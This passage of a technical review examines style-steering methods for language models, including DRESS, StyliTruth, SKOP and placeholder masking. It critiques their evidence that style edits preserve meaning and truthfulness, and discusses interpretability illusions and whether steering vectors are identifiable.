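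To test the separation, the researchers projected the activations for styled and plain answers onto the truth subspace. The two groups were apart before deflation and largely overlapped afterwards. But step 2 makes this overlap almost inevitable, because it removes the main style differences from that subspace before the test. The test confirms that the procedure worked as designed, but it can't show whether the removed part was important for truth.

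### How much of the truth signal is lost

Shen and colleagues argue that deflation removes very little. They measure the loss as the share of the truth differences' squared length that lies in the style subspace:

$$\frac{\sum_i \|V_s^\top \delta_{t,i}\|^2}{\sum_i \|\delta_{t,i}\|^2} \approx \frac{K}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. They call the loss negligible because $K$ is much smaller than $d$.

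The approximation assumes that the truth differences have no particular relation to the style subspace. Yet StyliTruth uses deflation only in the shared heads, where, according to its own diagnosis, the two overlap. In the example above, $K/d$ is 50%, but the actual loss is 34 out of 52, or 65%.

In practice, $K$ is not much smaller than $d$. StyliTruth did best with $K = 64$, which is half of the 128 numbers in each of this model's heads, so half of the squared length would be lost even if style and truth were unrelated.

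The number of directions, $K$, matters little over a wide range. With $K$ from 16 to 96, between 48.6% and 50.0% of the Chinese answers were truthful and informative. At $K = 128$, the style subspace fills the whole head, so deflation leaves no direction for steering towards truth, and StyliTruth can edit truth only in the heads that aren't shared. It still scored 41.7%, compared with 31.9% for a version that edits truth in the shared heads without deflation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not editing truth in the shared heads, although the two runs may also differ in the number of style directions.

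### What StyliTruth achieves

GPT-4o, instructed to ignore style, judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful. The table shows the main results on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, in percent. The Chinese style is that of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and the English style is Shakespeare's. LM-Steer is an older method that transforms the model's output embeddings.

| Method | Chinese: style | Meaning | Truthful and informative | English: style | Meaning | Truthful and informative |
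|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 68.1 | – | – | not reported |
| LM-Steer | 7.5 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 38.8 | 64.6 | 23.6 |
| ITI | 97.5 | 34.8 | 9.7 | 98.8 | 75.9 | 19.4 |
| DRESS | 98.8 | 48.8 | 30.6 | 97.5 | 81.5 | 33.3 |
| StyliTruth | 91.3 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 38.9 |

The unedited model's score comes from the test of subspace sizes, where $K = 0$ leaves the model unchanged. Shen and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but the truthfulness scores in this table are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests 72 questions. In Chinese, the unedited model would then have given 49 good answers, compared with 22 with DRESS and 36 with StyliTruth, so StyliTruth recovers about half of the good answers lost with DRESS.

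In English, StyliTruth gave good answers to 28 of the 72 questions, compared with 24 for DRESS. The standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so this 5.6-point gain could easily be chance. The 19.4-point gain in Chinese probably isn't. StyliTruth also beat DRESS in both languages on three smaller models. Its average lead over all eight comparisons was 9.6 points, which is better evidence than the English result alone, even if the questions were the same each time.

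Much of the improvement in Chinese comes from answering the question at all. Truthful answers rose from 25 to 37, while informative ones rose from 29 to 56. When asked what the Emancipation Proclamation did, the DRESS model replied only that it was a long story and asked what the user thought had happened. The researchers call this problem "truthfulness collapse", which doesn't describe the failure well, though it is a serious one.

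The judge's instructions also differed between the languages. In Chinese, the judge had to decide whether an answer was correct "to some extent" and helpful in any respect, while in English it had to decide whether the answer was correct and helpful. The higher Chinese scores therefore don't show that style edits preserve truth better in Chinese.

Part of StyliTruth's lead in Chinese could come from applying the style more weakly. Its style intensity is 7.5 points below that of DRESS, and a method can keep most answers truthful by hardly changing them, as LM-Steer does. A fairer test would lower the strength of DRESS until its style intensity was also about 91%. In English, the two methods have equal style intensity, so this objection doesn't apply, but StyliTruth's gain is small.

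StyliTruth also learns from true and false answers to the kind of question it is tested on, while DRESS doesn't. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers divided TruthfulQA between training and testing. Even if the two sets don't overlap, the truth directions could reflect how TruthfulQA's answers are phrased, so a test on other factual questions would be more convincing.

The method still produces obvious factual errors. One of its printed answers includes the claim that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat, which is a popular misconception. Another correctly ranks the United States first for Nobel laureates but places Britain and Sweden close behind, although Britain has only about a third as many.

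Three variants of the method help to show which parts matter in Chinese:

| Version | Overall style score | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| StyliTruth | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Without deflation | 11.0 | 31.9 |
| Without adaptive strength | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Style edit first, then a second pass with a truth edit | 1.6 | 34.7 |

(The paper prints 20.2% for truthfulness without adaptive strength, but its combined score for that row only works out with 29.2%.)

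Adding a truth edit without deflation produced only one more good answer than DRESS. Both style and truth suffered, though the two-number example would lead us to expect only the loss in style. Truth may have suffered because both edits push along the same directions and together overshoot.

In the last variant, the second pass removed nearly all of the style and hardly improved truthfulness, perhaps because it started from an answer that was already damaged. It seems more promising to reverse the order, so that the model first answers without any edit, when 68.1% of its answers are good, and then rewrites its answer in the style. Shen and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would show whether editing style and truth together is worthwhile.

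### Keeping attention on the important words

TruthfulQA mostly tests facts that a model learned in training. A steered model can also get facts in the prompt wrong. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) traces one cause of these errors to attention. Style edits could have the same side effect, although the paper's method for addressing it isn't designed for writing style.

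To gather information from earlier tokens, an attention head computes a vector called a query for the current token and a vector called a key for each token it can read. The score of token $j$ is the dot product of the query $q$ and the key $k_j$, divided by a constant $\sqrt{d}$. The head converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Luo and colleagues study steering that adds $\lambda r$ to the query, which changes the difference between two tokens' scores by

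$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r \cdot (k_a - k_b)$$

Attention moves from some tokens to others when their scores change by different amounts, but not when all scores rise by the same amount.

Suppose the price in a maths problem has the key (2, 1) and an unimportant word has the key (0, 1). Ignoring constants, steering with $r = (-1, 1)$ changes the price's score by −1 and the other word's by +1, so the head attends less to the price. The keys differ only in their first entry, so setting the first entry of $r$ to 0 fixes this. The resulting vector, (0, 1), raises both scores by 1 and doesn't shift attention between the two words.

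Making the steering vector perpendicular to all differences between keys would fix the problem but also cancel the steering, because this kind of steering works only by moving attention. Even removing directions that covered just 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

The researchers' method, SKOP, blocks only some of the movement of attention. It uses 4,000 ordinary examples to find each head's focus tokens, the smallest group that receives 80% of the attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, there are fewer than 30 of them. SKOP then collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of all other tokens, finds the few directions that account for 90% of their squared length, and removes those directions from the steering vector. Attention can still move among the focus tokens. SKOP edits the steering vectors only in the 20% of heads where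 steering would disturb the focus tokens most.

These are the results for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The TruthfulQA column shows the effect of steering towards truthfulness, and the others show average accuracy on unrelated tasks while the model was steered towards truthfulness or one of three other behaviours:

| Method | TruthfulQA | School maths | Science questions | Following instructions |
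|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 26.2 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 11.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 25.0 |

SKOP keeps nearly all of the gain in truthfulness and avoids most of the damage. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best regardless of side effects. A careful user of ordinary query steering would accept a weaker effect to lose less accuracy.

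In one of the maths problems, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. When steered towards power-seeking, the model answered that the cost of the pizza was missing. With SKOP, it gave the right answer, $18, and added a remark about building "strategic influence". In 11 of 100 such problems, ordinary steering made the model wrongly answer that information was missing, and SKOP reduced this to one. The power-seeking score hardly changed, at 2.50 and 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4.

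The smaller size of SKOP's edits doesn't explain these results. When the researchers shrank the original vectors in the risky heads to the same length as SKOP's, truthfulness was almost the same (64.5, compared with 64.1 for SKOP), but average accuracy on maths and common-sense questions was only 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP. They also steered the risky heads with each part of the vector separately. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss in accuracy. This evidence for SKOP's choice of directions is stronger than StyliTruth's, because the researchers tested what the removed part does and controlled for the size of the edit.

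The SKOP experiment closest to a style edit steers the model to put its answer in quotation marks. Each prompt contains a fact hidden in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the model retrieved the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. It also used the quotation marks more often with SKOP (71.6%) than with query steering (36.4%), although in the shortest texts it used them slightly less often with SKOP.

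SKOP would need changes to work with DRESS. DRESS edits a head's activation after the head has gathered its information, so the edit can't alter that head's own attention. It does alter later layers' queries and keys at the same time, because both are computed from vectors that the edit changes. Luo and colleagues leave edits of this kind to future work. Their method also protects a model's access to the prompt, which wouldn't help with the Nobel question, where the model has to recall the answer.

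### Hiding the facts while steering

A more direct way to protect facts in the prompt is to hide them from the steered model and put them back afterwards. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) does this for customer support, where a reply should sound empathetic or formal but mustn't change an order number.

Their system first extracts six types of detail from the customer's message: name, order number, product, problem, urgency and sentiment. It finds them using search patterns, software that recognizes names, and word lists, then stores them in a knowledge graph, a small network of labelled facts with links such as the one between an order and a product. Next, it replaces each detail in the message with a placeholder for its type, so "Alex" becomes a marker for a customer's name. The model writes a steered reply to this masked message, and a simple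 program replaces the placeholders in the reply with the original details. If the graph has two candidates for a placeholder, the program picks the one with the higher confidence score.

The researchers also build the steering vectors from texts with placeholders instead of real details, so that no particular product or name can enter the vector. This probably matters less than masking the message, because random details mostly average out anyway, and placeholders would not remove a consistent difference, such as more apologies in the empathetic texts.

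Placeholders should completely prevent misspelled details, because a program copies in text such as "ORD-1234" exactly. But they work only if the model includes them in its reply, which it rarely did. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the share of details in the graph that appeared word for word in the reply. In a test of 100 empathetic replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share was 0.56% with the graph and zero without it. Each graph held about 7.5 details, so the 100 replies together contained only about four of roughly 750. In the main study of six Llama models and both styles, the averages were between 1.2% and 3.7%.

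A score of exactly zero without the graph is odd, because a reply to a complaint about headphones would normally mention headphones. Something in the prompts or the scoring may have kept the details out of both versions. The reported significance is also doubtful. The researchers report an effect size of 0.225 and p = 0.0001 after correcting for multiple tests. With 100 cases, that effect size implies an uncorrected p of about 0.11 if one treats the two sets of replies as independent, or about 0.03 if one compares them case by case.

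The program deletes any placeholder it can't fill, so no placeholder remained in a finished reply. The researchers present this as a sign of reliability, but it doesn't show whether the replies contain the right facts. The system can switch from steering to a written instruction when a reply is empty, cut off or too long, but it never did so in 1,200 replies. A missing order number doesn't trigger the switch. An easy improvement would be to check for required placeholders and ask the model to try again if any are missing.

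The style control was also weak. In three of the six models, the replies meant to be formal contained more empathetic words than those meant to be empathetic, and in a fourth the counts were equal. The replies meant to be empathetic were easier to read in five of the six models. So the experiment doesn't yet show that masking can preserve facts under a strong style edit. Even perfect copying would protect only the copied details. A reply could give the right name and order number and still tell the customer that a delayed parcel had arrived.

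## Testing whether the subspace carries style and only style

Ma and colleagues conclude that DRESS "successfully isolates style from semantics". This conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Style can be read from the subspace. To show this, a probe should tell styled answers from plain ones using only the activations' positions within the subspace, on texts that played no part in finding it.
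- Editing within the subspace changes the style. To show this, one has to edit the model and compare the answers with those from an equally large edit elsewhere.
- Meaning is absent from the subspace. To show this, a probe for content should do no better than chance within the subspace, and edits there should leave the content of the answers alone.

The edited answers have high style intensity, so DRESS can almost certainly change a model's style. The evidence that its subspace doesn't also encode meaning is much weaker.

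### The density plots

To check the subspace, Ma and colleagues picked one edited head at random and made density plots (smoothed maps of where the points lie) of its activations for styled and plain answers, two directions at a time. The two groups were clearly separated along the top two directions of the style subspace but nearly coincided along the 17th and 18th, the first two that DRESS discards. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* has the same kind of plot for StyliTruth, again for one random head, and a matching plot for truthful and untruthful answers.

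The method itself makes this result likely. DRESS edits a head only if a probe can separate styled answers from plain ones using that head's activations, so the two groups must differ along some direction. SVD then puts the directions with the largest differences first, so the discarded directions can't contain a large average difference. Ma and colleagues also don't mention using held-out texts for the plot.

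The plot would look similar if the groups differed consistently in length or politeness, because SVD picks up any consistent difference. The largest variation may not be in style. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, it was mostly in structure and format.

The overlap along two discarded directions is also weak evidence about the other 110, because small differences add up. Suppose the groups' averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation along each of the 112 discarded directions, which would be hard to see in a density plot. If the directions vary independently, the groups are $0.1 \times \sqrt{112} \approx 1.06$ standard deviations apart overall. A probe could then classify about 70% of the answers correctly without using the style subspace.

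The main problem is that the plots compare only styled and plain answers. Testing whether the style subspace contains meaning requires comparing answers with different meanings. The DRESS data would allow a crude version of this test, since about half of the pairs come from old plays or the novel and the rest from ordinary chatbot questions. If the plain answers from these two sources separated along the top directions, the subspace would contain something besides the intended style, quite possibly topic.

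### Tests that the subspace could fail

One could find the subspace from pairs about some topics, such as travel and cooking, and test it on others, such as law and medicine. If the probe's accuracy fell sharply, the subspace would depend on the topics in the training pairs. One could also test the subspace on other styles. If a Shakespearean subspace separated legal English from plain English as well as it separated Shakespearean English from plain English, it might carry formality, or any difference from a chatbot's usual prose.

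Probe accuracy also needs a baseline, because even a random subspace keeps part of the difference between styled and plain answers. Suppose the average activations for styled and plain answers are four standard deviations apart in an attention head, so a probe using all 128 numbers can reach 98% accuracy. If the activations vary equally in every direction, 16 random directions typically keep about 35% of that distance, or 1.4 standard deviations. A probe limited to those directions could still reach about 76% accuracy, so the style subspace would have to do clearly better than 76%.

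Random subspaces are also a good baseline for edits, as long as the edits have the same length. Otherwise, a stronger style might come from a larger edit instead of a better direction. Tran and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing part of their steering vector.

Another test is to remove the subspace. If the columns of $V$ are its directions, this changes each activation $u$ to

$$u' = u - VV^\top u$$

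One could set the activations' positions in the DRESS subspace to zero while an otherwise unedited model follows a prompt to write like Shakespeare. If the style disappears but the answers keep their content, the model needs the subspace for the style and not for the meaning. If the style remains, the model can also produce it without the subspace, though DRESS would still be useful. Setting the positions to their average for plain answers, instead of to zero, would keep the activations closer to normal.

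The main text of the DRESS paper reports none of these tests.

### Probing for content

A study of reasoning suggests a way to test whether a subspace contains meaning. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered a small model to re-check its work less on maths problems. They suspected that the steering vector also contained information about the problems, so they looked for the directions that carried that information.

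They ran 100 problems, without solutions, through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and averaged one layer's activations over the tokens of each problem. They then subtracted the overall average and applied SVD. The top $k$ directions form a content subspace. To test it, they trained probes to identify which of seven branches of mathematics a problem came from, using either the part of the activation inside the subspace or the part outside it:

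| Directions in the content subspace | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 60% |
| 4 | 39% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 11% |
| 16 | 53% | 5% |

The probe reached 65% accuracy on the whole activation, compared with about 14% for guessing. The researchers chose a subspace of four directions, the smallest number in the table for which the part of the activation inside the subspace was more informative than the part outside it.

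This test is better than the density plots because it checks both parts of the activation for content. But the 5% in the last row is suspicious. A probe with no information should score close to 14%, and 5% is about 2.7 standard errors below that. The likely cause is that the researchers found the directions using all 100 problems, including the ones they then tested the probes on. Removing directions fitted to the same problems can make similar problems look artificially different. Finding the directions with one set of problems and testing them on another would avoid this.

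Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that even a successful probe of this kind wouldn't show that content had contaminated the steering vector. For indirect evidence, they removed the content subspace from the vector and measured the model's accuracy on 500 problems. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 50.4%, a gain of 0.8 points, or four problems, which could easily be chance. At half the steering strength, the gain was only 0.2 points.

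Those vectors already included another improvement, which has stronger evidence. The usual method builds the vector from every place where a word such as "wait" suggests that the model is re-checking its work. Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model from 541 such places and kept the 36 where it re-checked its work in at least eight of ten attempts. Building the vector from only those 36 raised accuracy from 42.6% to 49.6%. Five vectors, each built from 36 places chosen at random, averaged 42.5%, so the gain didn't come from using fewer examples.

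For DRESS, one would train probes to identify the topic from the 16 style directions in each edited head, then compare them with probes given 16 random directions. But topic is only one part of meaning. A subspace could contain no information about topic and still affect whether a reply asks a question or answers one, which was the error in the tourist example.

### Why a successful edit can mislead

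It is tempting to conclude that if an edit within a subspace changes the style, the model must normally use that subspace for style. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this doesn't follow. They study activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies part of an activation from one run into the other. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the activation $h$ to

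$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h) \cdot v\big)\,v$$

where $h'$ is the activation for the other input.

Their small example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The input affects the output through $h_3$. The first number, $h_1$, is disconnected, which means it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, $h_2$, is dormant, which means it is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

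Suppose the input is 1 and the other input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching $h_3$ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out $h_3$, also gives an output of 5. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch uses the difference in the disconnected number, $h_1$, to change the dormant number, $h_2$, which then changes the output, although the network normally uses neither.

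Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the model scores "Mary" higher than "John" as the next word. They searched one feed-forward block for a direction that records which name came first. Patching along the best direction removed 46.7% of the gap between the two scores. After they deleted the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly widened the gap, which suggests that the block normally contributes little to this task. A direction in the vector that passes between layers kept most of its effect in the same test.

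Feed-forward blocks are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2, they convert 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect the output. DRESS edits attention heads, whose output matrices convert 128 numbers into 5,120, so they needn't lose anything. DRESS also takes its directions from real differences between activations, so they are unlikely to be entirely dormant. But its edits are about three times as large as the average difference, which could push activations to values the unedited model rarely produces.

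Someone who only wants Shakespearean answers may not care whether the model normally uses the edited directions. Knowing this matters more for predicting side effects, because we can infer little from a model's behaviour on ordinary text about how it handles unusual activations.

### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call their finding an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop the search method used on GPT-2, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the finding as a simple fact about how activations relate to outputs.

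They apply the GPT-2 test to the small network. For the direction (0, 0, 1), which is $h_3$ alone, deleting the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that the network obviously uses.

However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and their calculation doesn't rescale the remainder to that length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but here it removes the loss. The rescaled direction is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives 5.

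Their broader criticism of the test still holds for this network, because the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. When a network has a single output, only one direction affects that output, so every starting direction leaves the same remainder. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the real one keeps only 20%. The test is more informative for the GPT-2 block, which has 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues also note that the labels in their small example are somewhat artificial, since rotating the activation space can make the misleading direction play the role of the real one.

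The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the GPT-2 result. Patching changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often share a task, so if patching one part consistently removes half of the preference, the effect is significant even if the final answer rarely changes.

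Wu and colleagues argue that the distribution of activations can't support strong causal claims by itself, because activations that correlate closely with a concept may have little or no effect on the model's predictions. This limitation applies to the density plots for DRESS and StyliTruth.

The disagreement seems to have narrowed since. Atticus Geiger, one of the authors of the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

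### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a steering vector works through directions that the model normally uses, other vectors may work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are usually non-identifiable, meaning that infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions produce the same behaviour.

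They assume that the model is smooth enough for small changes in an activation to have roughly linear effects, that the prompts are varied enough for different traits to produce different activations, and that steering can affect the output at all. They don't assume that a trait is independent of the topic.

Under these assumptions, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the scores $o$ for the next token to approximately

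$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. If there is a vector $v_0$ for which $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and so does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$. For example, if the scores depend only on the first two of three numbers, steering with (1, 2, 0) and with (1, 2, 7) gives the same result.

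The three assumptions don't guarantee that such a $v_0$ exists. A model may have 50,000 scores and only 4,000 numbers in an activation, so every direction could affect at least one score. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that few directions matter in practice: 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But they count only directions whose effect is above a threshold, so the others may have weak effects that become noticeable when the edit is large. $J$ also varies from prompt to prompt, and adding $v_0$ gives a truly equivalent vector only if $v_0$ has no effect on the scores for any prompt. The proof therefore makes it plausible that many vectors have nearly the same effect, at least for small edits.

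This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless for style editing, because a vector that changes no output can't change the meaning either. Two vectors could also add the same amount of style but affect the meaning differently. That would be more serious, because they would score the same on a test that measured only style.

Venkatesh and Kurapath built mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of prompts each. They steered Qwen and Llama models on 100 other prompts, with and without random perpendicular vectors added to the style vectors, and scored the answers using marker words and simple stylistic features. The scores differed by an average of 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, both below the 0.2 that the researchers treat as the threshold for a negligible difference.

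But the random vectors alone had 96% to 101% of the steering vectors' measured effect. A vector that the model ignores should have no effect. Most likely, neither kind of vector changed the scores much. Judging from the reported figures, the formality scores were around 0.9 out of 1, which leaves little room for improvement. The researchers also expected a high correlation between the scores with and without the random vector, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

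They have since extended the work to five traits and to prompts with new topics and genres. To explain why random additions barely affect the trait scores, they compare the steering vector to a steady wind and the visible part of the random vector to turbulence, which may carry as much energy but has no consistent direction. If so, the random vector changes the outputs, perhaps including their meaning, without consistently changing the trait. A stronger experiment would first show that the steering vector clearly changes the style and that the random vector alone doesn't. It would then check whether adding the random vector affects either style or meaning.

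Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions that could single out one vector:

- The activation is a linear mixture of independent traits whose values don't follow a bell curve. A method called independent component analysis can then separate the traits.
- The true vector has few non-zero entries, and the researcher can observe its effects on many outputs.
- The trait appears in several settings in which the accidental correlations change but its own signal stays the same.
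- The vectors for different layers are related in a known way, so that each layer helps to narrow down the others.

These conditions come from established results in other areas and still need to be tested on steering vectors. The independence condition is doubtful for literary styles, because archaic wording often goes with particular topics. Using several settings seems more practical. For example, one could collect Shakespearean pairs about travel, law and cooking and keep only the directions that appear in all three. This would remove directions for topics specific to one set, but not those for a change GPT-4 made in every rewrite, such as making the speaker more polite.

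### What pairs with the same content can reveal

Contrast pairs provide some of the information that a model's behaviour alone can't. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) show that pairs of examples with the same content and different styles are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the content part. Content here means whatever stays the same within each pair, and style means whatever can change, so if GPT-4's rewrites regularly replace technology with magic, that change counts as style.

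The style part of an activation can still contain content even when the content part is correctly identified. Suppose the topic of a text adds $c \times (1, 1)$ to an activation and its style adds $s \times (1, 0)$, so the activation is $(c + s,\; c)$. Two texts on the same topic differ only in the first number, so contrast pairs correctly identify (1, 0) as the style direction and the second number as content. But the first number is $c + s$, which still depends on the topic.

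But the first number also depends on the topic. If war has $c = 3$ and gardening has $c = 0$, a plain text about war with $s = 0$ has the activation (3, 3), and an archaic text about gardening with $s = 3$ has (3, 0). Both texts have the same position along the style direction. A probe given only this position could partly predict the topic of other texts, even though the pairs were perfect.

An edit along (1, 0) could then change the meaning, depending on how the later layers use the two numbers. If they get the topic from the second number alone, the edit leaves the meaning intact, even though a probe can find topic information along the style direction. If they also use the first number, making a text about gardening more archaic could bring in talk of war. The contrast pairs can't distinguish these cases, so one has to edit the activations and check whether the content of the answers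 changes.
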